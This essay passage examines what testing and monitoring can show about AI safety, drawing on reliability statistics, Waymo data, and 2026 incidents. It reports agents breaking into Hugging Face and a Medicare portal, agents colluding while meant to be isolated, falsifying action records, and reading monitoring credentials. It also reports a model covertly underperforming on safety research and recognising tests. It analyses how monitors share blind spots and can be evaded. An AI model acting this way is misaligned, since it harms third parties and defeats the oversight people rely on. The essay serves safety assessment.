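An AI developer running a million copies of a model at once could complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. This would be expensive, and it would miss any failure that develops only after a year of continuous work. But for many claims about AI, the amount of testing required is no longer the main obstacle.

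In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their paper from two decades earlier and thought its basic message was still valid. Some targets had become even stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the failure rate the country had allowed 20 years earlier. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked each result as a pass or a fail was right.

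Grading is a serious problem in testing language models, because nobody can read three billion answers and another model has to grade them. If the grader misses one failure in ten at random, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by only about a tenth. If it misses every failure of one kind, such as a subtle error in a drug dose, the tests provide no evidence about that kind of failure, however many tests are run.

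Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that the lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They called it absurd to apply one limit to everything from a few lines of reactor code to air traffic control, correcting a common misreading that credits them with a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000.

### Starting from what one can defend

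Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An engineer might have good reasons to be 90% confident that a car meets its design goal, but no reason to prefer one detailed prior to another. When the tests produce few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the conclusion.

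With conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer doesn't have to choose a single prior. She states only the confidence she can defend, and the method uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable result.

Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose a company is 90% confident, before any road tests, that its car is 100 times safer than that. The least favourable prior assigns the other 10% to the car being only just worse than a human driver. A clean record would quickly rule out a terrible car, because such a car would soon kill someone, but it would not easily distinguish a slightly unacceptable car from a safe one.

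Now suppose the car drives 69 million miles without a death. The very safe car had a 99% chance of achieving this, and the slightly unacceptable one had a 47% chance. The company's confidence that its car is at least as safe as a human driver is now

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95.

A company that started with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles. The 3/n bound, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles, the figure the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published in 2016.

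This reduction in testing is justified only if the initial 90% confidence is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company could justify such confidence by giving the car a simple safety system, without machine learning, that can stop it and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A developer of AI agents could do something similar with the program that limits payments, but it is much harder to see what would justify 90% confidence in the agent itself. The method also cannot support a stronger claim than the engineer made at the start. If the company had no reason then to think its car was more than 100 times safer than a human driver, no number of clean miles would support that claim.

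### Widening use in stages

A developer can also gather evidence by releasing a system to a few users and adding more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how quickly it is reasonable to expand. They ask how likely the system is to get through the next period without a mishap, which is often what the person approving the expansion needs to know. They don't try to establish a failure rate.

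Suppose the developer is 92% confident that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Bishop and colleagues assume the worst about the other 8%. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes them extremely rarely will probably not cause one soon, so the worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency. Even then, a period without a mishap justifies 95% confidence that five times as much further use will also be free of mishaps. With a fixed fleet of vehicles, two months without a mishap are enough to approve the next ten.

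A growing fleet uses up that allowance faster. If vehicles join at a constant rate, one clean year justifies only about another year and a half of driving.

Software can spread much faster than vehicles. Suppose 10,000 people try an AI agent for 30 days without a serious failure. That is 300,000 user-days, which would support 1.5 million more. If the developer then releases the agent to 100 million people, they will exceed those 1.5 million user-days in about 22 minutes. If the developer instead expands each month only as far as the method allows, to 50,000 users in the second month and 300,000 in the third, it can pass 100 million in the seventh. Staging the release therefore delays it by about half a year, which seems a modest delay if a failure could be serious.

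But the calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, and an agent's first users may be employees and enthusiasts, with criminals arriving later. Few developers could defend 92% confidence that a language model has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think their method suits a truck doing a limited job in a protected mine far better than a car on public roads. An agent in open-ended deployment resembles the truck even less than the car does.

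### Waymo's 271 million miles

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo's self-driving cars had covered just over 20 million miles on public roads. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's estimate.

This does not show that Waymo has passed RAND's test, which requires an unchanged car to drive 275 million miles in unchanging conditions without a death. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also expanded its operations during the years the comparison covers.

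Waymo's record is excellent evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. Because injuries are much more common than deaths, a difference in injury rates shows up after far fewer miles. An outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by the American road safety institute IIHS, found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

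Waymo's figures comparing its cars with human drivers exclude freeways, however, so they don't cover the failures that led California to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The regulator found that Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones even after the company had taken corrective action. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101, and it paused freeway driving everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists five areas where it had been offering freeway rides in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

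The good record and the ban are consistent, because crash rates on city streets are weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, and injury counts leave out a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone. California's response fits the evidence well because it let the cars keep driving on city streets, where their record is strong.

### Tests have to resemble use

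Every figure so far holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system may be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

In open-ended deployment, the developer doesn't know what a fair sample of requests would be. Before release, it can guess what people will ask or reuse conversations with an earlier model, but people will give a more capable model different work. After release, it can sample real conversations as far as privacy allows, but what people ask keeps changing.

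The tests also have to be independent. If 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the bound would then be 3%, not 0.03%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds doubts about independence to conservative Bayesian inference, and finds that failures can sometimes make an assessor more confident in a reliability claim. This can happen because a perfect record is also what we would see if the tests were all much alike.

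The records also need enough detail to distinguish one kind of mistake from another. Suppose a car's safety monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. If the log doesn't record whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake, nobody can tell how dangerous the mistakes were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use the data cautiously. A developer has the same problem if it counts an unnecessary refusal and a leaked password as one "failure" each.

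### Models that recognise tests

A language model, unlike a car's brakes, may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can detect that it is in a test. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, and people would do so about 92% of the time. Models have become much more capable since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

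Even a large number of tests can be nearly worthless if the model recognises most of them. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of them. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound on its failure rate in real use is 3%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. Developers can make tests more realistic, but they don't know exactly what share a model still recognises.

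Even a small doubt of this kind can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gave an example in a workshop talk. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in a hundred chance. A passenger who doesn't know which kind of airliner they are boarding faces a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the 10%. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that an AI model behaves much worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, running more of the same tests hardly reduces the risk.

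Models can also perform below their ability in some tests. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task appeared to be research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when it appeared to be safety research. Its responses did not mention holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The gap was larger when the model seemed to have ethical doubts about a task, and it grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

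Test evidence is weaker if a model can withhold effort. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability may reflect low effort, a doubt that reviewers raised about Google DeepMind's safety case. Developers also increasingly use models for safety research, where the same problem arises. If a model searches another system for dangerous behaviour and finds none, the system may have none, or the model may not have searched thoroughly. One check is to plant known faults and count how many the model finds, although a model that recognises the planted faults could report only those.

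### Updates and new tools

A clean record is direct evidence only about the software version that produced it. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far such a record can support claims about a new version. Suppose the company whose car drove 69 million miles without a death updates its software. If its engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million.

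That is more than twice the miles the first version needed, even though the company has more evidence than when it started. The requirement is higher because the company's strongest belief, that the car was probably 100 times safer than a human driver, was about the old version. For the new version, it has only the weaker belief that the update probably did no harm. If the company had independent grounds for trusting the new version, it could state them and would need fewer miles.

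Tests in one setting give only limited evidence about safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios in a new setting without failing. Adding a thousand scenarios without failures from the old setting raises confidence in its safety from about 84% to 90%. More scenarios from the old setting would barely help, because the remaining doubt is partly about whether the new setting is harder.

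Language models are a difficult case for these methods because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the reason for the update. If a developer put a number on its confidence that nothing got worse, it would need evidence for that number. The problem is simpler with new tools. If a model passed 10,000 tests when it could only write text, and a customer then lets it send money, none of those tests covered sending money.

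### Forecasting rare behaviour

Ordinary testing records only whether a model failed, but a developer can often also estimate how close it came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test prompt would produce a particular harmful response, even if the model has not yet given one. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

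Suppose the highest probability of a particular harmful response to any one prompt is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the trend continues, a million prompts will include one that produces the response 1% of the time. The developer will probably have seen no failures in testing, but has good reason to expect some soon after release. Jones and colleagues found that the real trends, though less regular than this, let them forecast behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

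Testers can also search for prompts that make the rare response more likely, then correct their estimate for the search. If the search makes a kind of prompt 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested this method on small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), where it did better than both ordinary sampling and extrapolation from the models' internal activity.

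These methods extend what testing can show, but they depend on the same conditions. The correction for searching works only if the developer knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use, which it doesn't in open-ended deployment. An extrapolated trend may not continue, and harm may arrive much earlier than forecast because attackers don't choose prompts at random. Neither method will find a hazard nobody has thought of.

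### Is the science ready for claims?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the evaluator METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks developers cannot yet make verifiable claims about the largest risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk, the risk that people lose control of AI systems, "to put it generously, nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly become much more capable.

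Cotra therefore argues that companies' current claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and that before auditing them, outside investigators should help produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone could judge whether the investigators had done a good job.

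One objection is that writing a precise claim helps people find out which evidence is missing, as it did for the team that worked on the imaginary robot company. Cotra could answer that this works only if people treat the claim as a draft, and that a company under commercial pressure may present it as finished. Both points seem right. The argument applies only to claims about losing control of AI, where nobody agrees on how to measure the danger. It gives no reason to doubt a claim about missed allergies in a hospital's summaries, because pharmacists can count them.

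### Claims that developers can defend

The claims below run from those that evidence can support most firmly to those it can support least firmly.

1. **A component outside the model blocks a particular action.** Every such action has to pass through the component, and nobody, including the model, can be able to alter it. For example, a payment program can stop an agent from paying more than £100 at a time. Engineers can prove that the program works and use tests to look for ways around it.
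2. **On a specified kind of use, failures are rarer than a stated rate.** The tests have to be a random sample of that use, with reliable marking, an unchanged system and a model that does not behave differently under test. If pharmacists check 600 randomly chosen summaries for patients with allergies and find no omissions, the hospital can claim at most one omission in 200.
3. **The system causes less of a particular harm than whatever it replaces.** Both need the same definition of harm and similar conditions, and the harm has to be common enough to count. Waymo can say this about injuries on the city streets where it operates.
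4. **The next stage of a release will probably pass without a serious failure.** The developer needs prior confidence that it can defend, a clean record so far, later users who resemble earlier ones, and growth slow enough for the record to support. The operator of a fixed fleet of self-driving trucks in a mine might meet all of these.
5. **The model lacks a dangerous ability.** Skilled people have to have tried hard to bring the ability out, using the tools that users will have, and there has to be evidence that the model was not holding back. A developer might say this about breaking into well-defended computer networks, but only until the next update or new tool.
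6. **A known rare behaviour will appear about this often.** The prompts have to come from the same mix as in the tests, and the trend has to continue. A developer could use such a forecast to decide how many staff should review dangerous chemistry requests, but should not treat it as an upper limit.

### Claims that testing cannot support

- **The model will never do a particular thing, whatever the use.** Clean tests can push the bound on a failure rate down, but never to zero.
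- **The model fails less than once in a billion uses in open-ended deployment.** A developer could run three billion tests, but it can't draw a fair sample from uses that don't exist yet.
- **The model has no harmful aims, because it behaved well in every test.** A model that had such aims and recognised the tests could behave just as well.
- **The next version will be as safe as this one.** The old record supports this only together with separate evidence about what the update changed.
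- **There are no serious hazards besides the ones we tested for.** Tests sometimes reveal a surprise, but their absence doesn't show that the list is complete.
- **The chance of losing control of advanced AI this year is below one in a thousand.** If Cotra is right, nobody yet knows how to collect the evidence that would support a figure like this, or the evidence that would refute it.

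## Whether failures can be detected and reversed in time

Clean test results can't show that a model has no serious hazards left, so a developer should expect some failures after release. It then matters whether people can notice a failure and undo it before it does lasting damage. People who favour monitoring think they usually can, while those who favour restraint think that with the most capable systems, the first serious failure may leave no time to react. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long detection takes.

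### The time available

Monitoring can prevent lasting harm only if

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible.

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's files starts deleting ones that people need. Every night a program lists the day's deletions, and an employee who reads the list would notice a missing contract within two days. Restoring the files takes another day. The company keeps its backups for 30 days, so it can recover even if the employee goes on holiday for a fortnight. But this assumes that the agent can't delete the backups. If it can, the harm may become irreversible within a few seconds.

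Now suppose the agent emails a folder of patients' records to a stranger. Nobody can undo this once the message arrives. OpenAI's target of halting a model within 35 seconds of a decision would be too slow, even if someone made the decision immediately. The company has to check the email before it is sent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard like this. When a classifier flags an attempt to escape a testing environment, the safeguard blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is a form of prevention, and the classifier has to assess each action before anyone has seen the consequences.

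The average time to detect a failure can be misleading. If a company notices most failures within an hour but takes two months to notice one in 50, it should plan for the two months, because the lasting damage will occur in the slow cases.

### A monitor needs some model of what it watches

People can watch a system they can't fully describe, so monitoring might be a way around Cilliers's argument. To monitor it, they have to tell normal behavior from dangerous behavior, which requires some idea of what a failure looks like. If that idea had to be as detailed as the system itself, monitoring would be no easier than writing a complete description. Two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seem to suggest that it would have to be that detailed.

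The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose 12 kinds of disturbance can affect a system, a regulator has three responses, and using the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes. The regulator must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, which then lead to at least four different outcomes. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. To allow only one outcome, a regulator therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

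An agent in open-ended deployment can fail in far more ways than its developer has responses, but one response can often produce the same acceptable outcome for many failures, contrary to the law's assumption. For example, halting an agent stops it whether it was deleting files or sending spam. If one response can produce the same acceptable outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to D/(Rk), and a response that works for every disturbance is enough on its own. The law also doesn't account for the difficulty of choosing between responses. Even a monitor that can only halt an agent or let it continue has to detect when a halt is needed.

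The second result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title, which suggests that a monitor must contain a miniature copy of whatever it monitors.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes outcomes most predictable, as measured by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. If a regulator chooses at random in some state between two actions that lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable overall by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. A best regulator therefore never chooses at random between such actions, and the simplest best regulator takes exactly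 one action in each state. Its actions are then a function of the system's states, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

Critics object that this is a very thin sense of "model". If the outcome we care about is whether an agent is off overnight, a company that switches it off every evening is a perfect regulator. But the company does the same thing whatever state the agent is in, so its routine contains no information about the agent. The theorem's standard is also predictability rather than safety, so a regulator that reliably wiped the company's records every evening would score just as well. Finally, the theorem assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's true state, which is the hard part when the system is a neural network.

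John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proved a stronger version of the good regulator theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In his version, the regulator has to store information about a system before it receives its goal. If the range of possible goals is wide enough, it must store everything its observations reveal about how likely each state is. A regulator with one fixed goal can discard whatever doesn't matter for that goal. So how much a monitor has to model depends largely on how many kinds of failure people expect it to catch.

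### Looking for a few danger signs

A monitor may be able to catch failures in an AI system that is too complex to model, because it may need to recognise only a few danger signs. A smoke alarm similarly works without any information about what is burning. If a test is supposed to run offline, any internet connection is a reason to stop it, whatever the model is using it for. Anthropic built its classifier to detect unexpected internet access, among other signs.

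A good warning sign has to appear early in every failure that matters, and rarely at other times. Smoke alarms, for example, don't detect carbon monoxide. Someone also has to know where to look for the sign, as Anthropic discovered when it searched its records for cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. All happened in cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, although the model had been told it was in an offline simulation. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. An automated search had missed another set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while collecting records for METR, and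 found a fourth incident from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months because Anthropic was wrong about which tests were online.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At a minute each, people would have needed more than 75 working years to review these, so Anthropic had Claude do it. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Checking for a simple sign requires almost no model of the system, but it can produce so many false alarms that a person or another AI has to understand the system to sort through them.

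### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took the server offline and added protections, and testing resumed on 7 July.

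The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face was the first to notice. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took no more than about five days. Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the activity. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

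At that point neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's next alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including access credentials. The next day, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

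Much of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face replaced its credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign of tampering with public models. But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and nobody can undo that. The harm would probably have been worse if a criminal had taken the same material.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when OpenAI meant them to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant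 to fool an automated scorer, not people, but subtler falsification would have been harder to find. If an agent can alter the records that a monitor relies on, a lack of danger signs in those records is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is ample time to halt a test. However, it is easier to build a monitor that catches an incident after studying it. The staff who received the June alarm also let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had understood what it meant, or if a rule had required a pause until they did. OpenAI has now adopted such a rule for its most severe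 alarms.

### Failures that took months to come to light

Other incidents took much longer to emerge. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

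OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review that covered billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days after that. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for 38 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office did, and better monitoring would not have shortened that part of the delay.

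OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying no personal information was believed to have been accessed. Services Australia could repair the weakness in the portal, and the lasting harm seems to have been small. If the agent had copied patients' records, even immediate detection could not have undone the copying, but it would have let the government warn the patients three months sooner.

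On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

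This failure was easy to reverse because a spam filter had stopped the false tip. The filter worked without a model of Claude, and it protected the police better than Anthropic's monitoring did. But filters also let some false tips through. If this one had reached detectives, they might have spent weeks on it or suspected an innocent person, and a prompt warning from Anthropic would have mattered a great deal.

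Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes other incidents besides the false tip, in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web access. Anthropic found these incidents in its own tests and internal use, and notified the government agencies involved. It judged that the incidents had minimal real-world effects. Although the organisations can discard a form that Claude shouldn't have submitted, they can't take back data it has already read.

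Fast detection did little to limit the harm in any of these incidents. The harm stayed fairly small mainly because the agents were trying to finish a task rather than cause damage, or because something else limited it. Detection delays may also be longer than they look, because we know only about the failures that someone eventually found.

The incidents still count against one premise of the argument for restraint, that there will be no usable warning before a lethal failure. In 2026 developers survived several incidents that served as warnings, and they changed their practices. But OpenAI also had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face and didn't act on them in time, so having warnings is only mildly reassuring.

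### Monitors that fail together

A developer that doesn't trust one monitor can add a second, but how much this helps depends on how many of the first monitor's misses the second also misses. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 failures, the first misses 100. If the monitors are independent, the second misses ten of those, so 1% of failures get past both. If the second misses half of the 100, 5% get past both. If it misses all 100, 10% get past both, the same as with one monitor.

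Adding more monitors doesn't solve this problem if they share a blind spot. Suppose 5% of failures are of a kind that no monitor can recognise. Each monitor also independently misses about 5.3% of the other failures, so it misses 10% overall. Two such monitors together miss about 5.3% of all failures, and three miss about 5.01%, but adding more can't bring the rate below 5%. Running the same monitor repeatedly has the same weakness. For example, an employee who doesn't know that a contract matters will overlook its deletion every morning until the backups expire.

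Two monitors built on the same AI model, or on models with similar training, may well share blind spots. Wijk and colleagues had so many records to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the reviewed agents' point of view. They didn't catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

Anthropic likewise used Claude to review Claude's own transcripts. The review found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but not very strong evidence. Even if those four were a random sample, a monitor that misses half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four incidents also don't show how the review would handle a kind of incident that Claude doesn't recognise as a problem.

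Layers can also fail together because an agent that gets past one may be able to tamper with another. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI concluded that it needs several overlapping, independent controls.

Monitors are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. For example, one monitor could read the model's reasoning while another watches network traffic from a machine the model can't reach. It also helps if different organisations run them. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's records but noticed the break-in at least three days before OpenAI's alarm of 19 July, because it was watching its own systems. This doesn't always work. Neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police noticed anything until a developer told them.

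A developer can partly test whether two monitors share blind spots by planting failures. Suppose it plants 200, and each monitor misses 20. If their misses are independent, about two failures should get past both. If 15 do, the monitors have much the same weaknesses, and the developer should replace one of them with something different. But it can plant only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of, so the test can't rule out a blind spot that the monitors share with the people who built them.

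### Which harms people can recover from

Whether resilience is enough depends more on what people can still do after they discover a failure than on how complex the AI system is.

| Failure | What people can do afterwards | Can resilience cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files that have separate backups | Restore the files | Yes, if someone notices before the backups expire |
| An agent pays forged invoices | Stop the agent and absorb the loss | Yes, if limits keep the loss affordable |
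| An agent steals access credentials | Replace them | Yes for the credentials, but not for data already copied |
| A model omits allergies from patients' notes | Stop using it and check recent patients | Partly |
| A model gives a terrorist instructions for making a pathogen | Try to prevent their use | No, not reliably |
| A model disables its monitoring and the means of halting it | Possibly nothing | No |

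In the earlier example of a faulty update, a hospital's summaries omitted about 100 allergies a week. A better monitor can't help a patient who has already died of an allergic reaction, but it can protect later patients. About 50 patients are exposed if the hospital detects the problem in half a week, and more than 400 if it takes a month. Resilience can limit the number of people harmed, and regulators accept some harm from cars and medical devices when that number is low enough and the benefits are large enough.

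Some harms are slow but still hard to reverse. If doctors stop reading the original notes because the summaries are nearly always right, they may lose the ability to work without the summaries. No single day's records would show an obvious warning sign, and by the time a failure reveals the loss, retraining may take years. A hospital can guard against this by having doctors work without the summaries on some days and measuring how well they do, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

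Resilience is least useful when the failure prevents people from responding. If an agent deletes files, the company's staff can still stop it and restore the files. But if a model can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, or disable the system that would halt it, responding may take indefinitely long. In that case, no detection would be fast enough for monitoring to work. The developer would have to show beforehand that the model is unable or not inclined to do this, or that safeguards it can't tamper with would stop it.
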